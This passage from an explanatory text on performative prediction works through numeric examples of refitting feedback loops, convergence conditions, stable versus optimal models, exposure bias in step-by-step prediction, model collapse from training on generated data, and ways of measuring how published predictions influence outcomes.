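Each refit halves the prediction's distance from 2, so the gap between the two losses falls to a quarter of its size. If the firm instead pooled all its data from the start, the prediction would be 1.65 after nine refits, compared with 1.998.

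Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, extend this calculation to models with inputs. They assume that the outcome is a function of the input, plus α times the prediction, plus noise. For squared error, a model that fits the old data perfectly then has a true loss above its held-out loss by

α² × the average of (new prediction − old prediction)²

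With α = 0.5 and a change from no prediction (which counts as zero) to 1, this gives the 0.25 in the example. The gap is zero if the new model makes the same predictions as the old one, and can be large if the new model is much better.

### When refitting settles down

If the influence in the repair example is 1.5 instead of 0.5, successive fits predict 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1 days. The gap between true and held-out loss starts at 2.25, and each refit multiplies it by 2.25. A prediction of −2 still solves the equation, because outcomes would then average 1 − 3 = −2. But no job can take −2 days, and refitting moves the predictions away from that value.

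Negative influence, as in the traffic example, can make refits overshoot. Suppose traffic, measured relative to a normal day, averages 1 minus 1.5 times the prediction. Successive fits then predict 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.6. Moving only 40 per cent of the way from the old prediction to the new fit would take the prediction from 1 to 0.4 in one step, and it would then match average traffic, since 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method that uses regularisation to prevent large jumps between refits. Smaller steps don't help when the influence is above 1, since they still go in the wrong direction.

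Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence, which involves three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by 1. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters.
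- β is the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change as an example changes.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated refitting converges to a single model, and each refit multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For squared error and a single published number, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the repair example εβ/γ is 0.5, which matches the halving in the table. If any one of the three assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

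An analyst who knows a limit on ε can also bound a model's performative loss before using it. If the loss changes by at most K when an example moves by 1, the performative loss is at most the model's loss on the current data plus K × ε × the change in parameters. For absolute error, K is 1. If the repair firm changes its prediction from 1 to 1.5, the expected absolute error is at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 above its held-out value. But the firm can't learn ε from data collected before it published any predictions, because ε describes how people respond to them.

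### Stable and optimal models

A model is stable if, on the data that results from its use, no other model has a lower expected loss. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative loss, which is a model's expected loss on the data that results from its own use. In the repair example, a prediction of 2 is both stable and optimal because its loss consists only of noise.

The two can differ if the prediction also affects the noise. Suppose jobs with more time vary more, so that the noise variance is 0.5 plus half the prediction p. The performative loss is then

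(1 − p/2)² + 0.5 + p/2

The true loss is 1.5 at the stable prediction of 2, but only 1.25 at the optimal prediction of 1, even though jobs then take half a day longer than predicted on average. A firm that publishes 1 is unlikely to keep doing so. On its current data, a prediction of 1.5 has a loss of 1.0, so refitting seems to improve on 1.25. Once the firm publishes 1.5, the data change and the true loss is 1.31. Each later refit also looks like an improvement on held-out data, while the true loss climbs toward 1.5.

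Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while such a model is in use give no reason to change it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which refitting converges to the model with the highest performative loss. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which satisfies the condition for convergence.

Economists had debated much earlier whether a forecast that affects the outcome can come true. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a public prediction can still come true. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the prediction, it is at least 0 after a prediction of 0 and at most 1 after a prediction of 1, so some prediction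 from 0 to 1 must match its outcome. Without continuity, there may be no such prediction. For example, if every driver avoids a road when it is forecast to be more than half full, and every driver takes it otherwise, no forecast comes true.

The stable prediction of 2 shows that a prediction can come true without being good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same doubt about predictors that influence the data but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

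### Errors fed back in step-by-step prediction

A model can also change its own inputs without affecting the outside world. In *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural-Operator Surrogates*, Etienam, Blom and colleagues (2026) simulate an oil reservoir with a neural network that predicts the next pressures and fluid saturations from the current ones. After the first of 20 steps, the "current" values are the network's own predictions. If the network was trained only on correct values, these inputs differ from its training data. This is a covariate shift, which researchers call exposure bias.

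Let δ_n be the size of the error after n steps, and e_n the error that the model would make in the next step from a correct input. Suppose that two inputs a distance of 1 apart lead to predictions at most L apart. Then

δ_{n+1} ≤ L × δ_n + e_n

Each step multiplies the old error by up to L and adds a new error. If the model starts from correct values and e_n is always 0.01, the upper limits on the error after 20 steps are as follows.

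| Amplification L | Largest possible error after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 1.87 |

The one-step squared error is 0.0001 in all three cases, so a held-out loss computed from correct inputs can't distinguish them. The actual error can be smaller than these limits because errors in different directions partly cancel.

Etienam and colleagues therefore train the network on its own predictions through all 20 steps. They also add random noise to them about half the time, so that the network learns to correct small errors. They expect this to lower L but note that it may not. On held-out simulations, the network explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in pressure and saturation.

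The analyst can still estimate the true loss from past data here, because the reservoir doesn't respond to the predictions. Rolling-origin evaluation works if the analyst feeds the model's outputs back into it for the full number of steps each time. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) is named for a similar deterioration in language models that generate long chains of reasoning.

### Refitting on data that earlier models produced

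Sometimes the outcomes used for refitting also come from a model. A firm may fill in missing outcomes with predictions, and text written by language models can end up in the training data of later ones. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, analyse this for linear regression. The first model fits real outcomes. It then generates outcomes for the second model, with the usual amount of noise, and so on. With d coefficients, N examples per generation and noise variance σ², the excess loss of the n-th model is

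n × σ²d/(N − d − 1)

Each model inherits the errors of the previous one and adds the sampling error of its own fit. If σ² = 4, d = 10 and N = 111, each generation adds 0.4 to the excess loss, so the tenth model has an excess loss of 4.0 and a true loss of 8.0. Its held-out loss is only 4.4, the same as the first model's loss on real outcomes, because the ninth model generated the held-out outcomes. Even with unlimited data from the ninth model, the tenth would have an excess loss of 3.6.

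A model retrained on its own predictions deteriorates even without noise if there are fewer examples than coefficients. A least-squares fit then recovers only the part of the coefficient vector that lies in the span of its inputs, and sets the rest to zero. With half as many examples as coefficients and new inputs each time, the squared length of the vector halves in every generation, so about 3 per cent is left after five. If every generation uses the same inputs, the vector shrinks only once.

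Dohmatob and colleagues recommend adjusting the penalty in ridge regression, because the penalty that is best for real data can make the loss rise as the number of generated examples grows. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a penalty suited to the number of real examples behind the labels worked better, regardless of how many labels the model had generated.

These results assume that each generation's data replace the previous ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, keep the original data and all the generated batches. The i-th batch is then only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² as much to the excess loss. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so the excess loss never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model. The table continues the example.

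| Data for each new model | Excess loss of 10th model | Excess loss of 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest generated batch | 4.0 | 40 |
| Generated data only, in growing amounts | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Original data and all generated batches | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Original data only | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Keeping the original data limits the damage, but the generated data are still harmful in this example (last row). A hundred real batches would have reduced the excess loss to below 0.004.

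Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with small language models trained on children's stories. The loss rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones. For models that generate molecular structures, accumulation kept the loss roughly constant. For models that generate faces, the loss still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared.

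In all these experiments, the real process stayed the same. If it drifts, the original data become outdated. Keeping them still protects against the deterioration caused by training on the model's own predictions, but it adds to the error caused by drift. New real outcomes help with both problems. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevented the deterioration.

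### Measuring the influence of predictions

To estimate a performative loss before changing the model, the analyst has to know how outcomes respond to predictions, and ordinary records may not be enough to determine this. Suppose a firm has always published the prediction 2x. The outcome could be x plus half the prediction plus noise, or it could be 2x plus the same noise, with no effect from predictions. Both cases produce the same records. If the inputs follow N(0,1), the noise has variance 1 and the firm switches to predicting 3x, its true loss is 1.25 in the first case and 2 in the second. The held-out loss on the old data is 2 in both cases, which is too high in the first.

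The firm can distinguish the two worlds by adding a small random amount to each published prediction. If this amount has standard deviation 0.2, the outcome changes by half the amount in the first world and not at all in the second. With 2,500 examples, the estimated influence has a standard error of 1/(0.2 × √2,500) = 0.1, so an influence of 0.5 is easy to detect. The added amounts raise the expected loss by 0.01 in the first world and 0.04 in the second. Doubling their standard deviation would halve the standard error but quadruple the increase in loss.

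*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes this method for systems in continuous use and reports that the added noise can generally be smaller than the natural noise in the predictions. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes a version that measures how a change in one prediction affects the model's next prediction for the same item.

The firm must also record the prediction it published for each case, including any random change made to it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then train a second model to predict the outcome from both the input and the published prediction. The analyst can enter a new model's predictions into this second model to estimate the outcomes that would follow, and use those to estimate the new model's performative loss.

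Random changes to the predictions are not always necessary. If a delivery firm rounds its published times to the nearest 5 minutes, trips with unrounded predictions of 32.4 and 32.6 minutes are almost identical, but customers see 30 for one and 35 for the other. Any jump in outcomes at 32.5 minutes measures the effect of the published time. The method assumes that a prediction affects only its own case, which is doubtful for traffic, where one driver's change of route affects other drivers.

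Data from before deployment show what happens without any published prediction. In the repair example, jobs averaged 1 day before the firm published anything and 1.5 days after it published 1. If nothing else changed, the influence is 0.5, and the firm can go straight to the stable prediction of 2. But if a shortage of parts caused the increase, the true influence is zero and the right prediction is 1.5. Random changes to the published prediction avoid this confusion because the cases being compared come from the same period.
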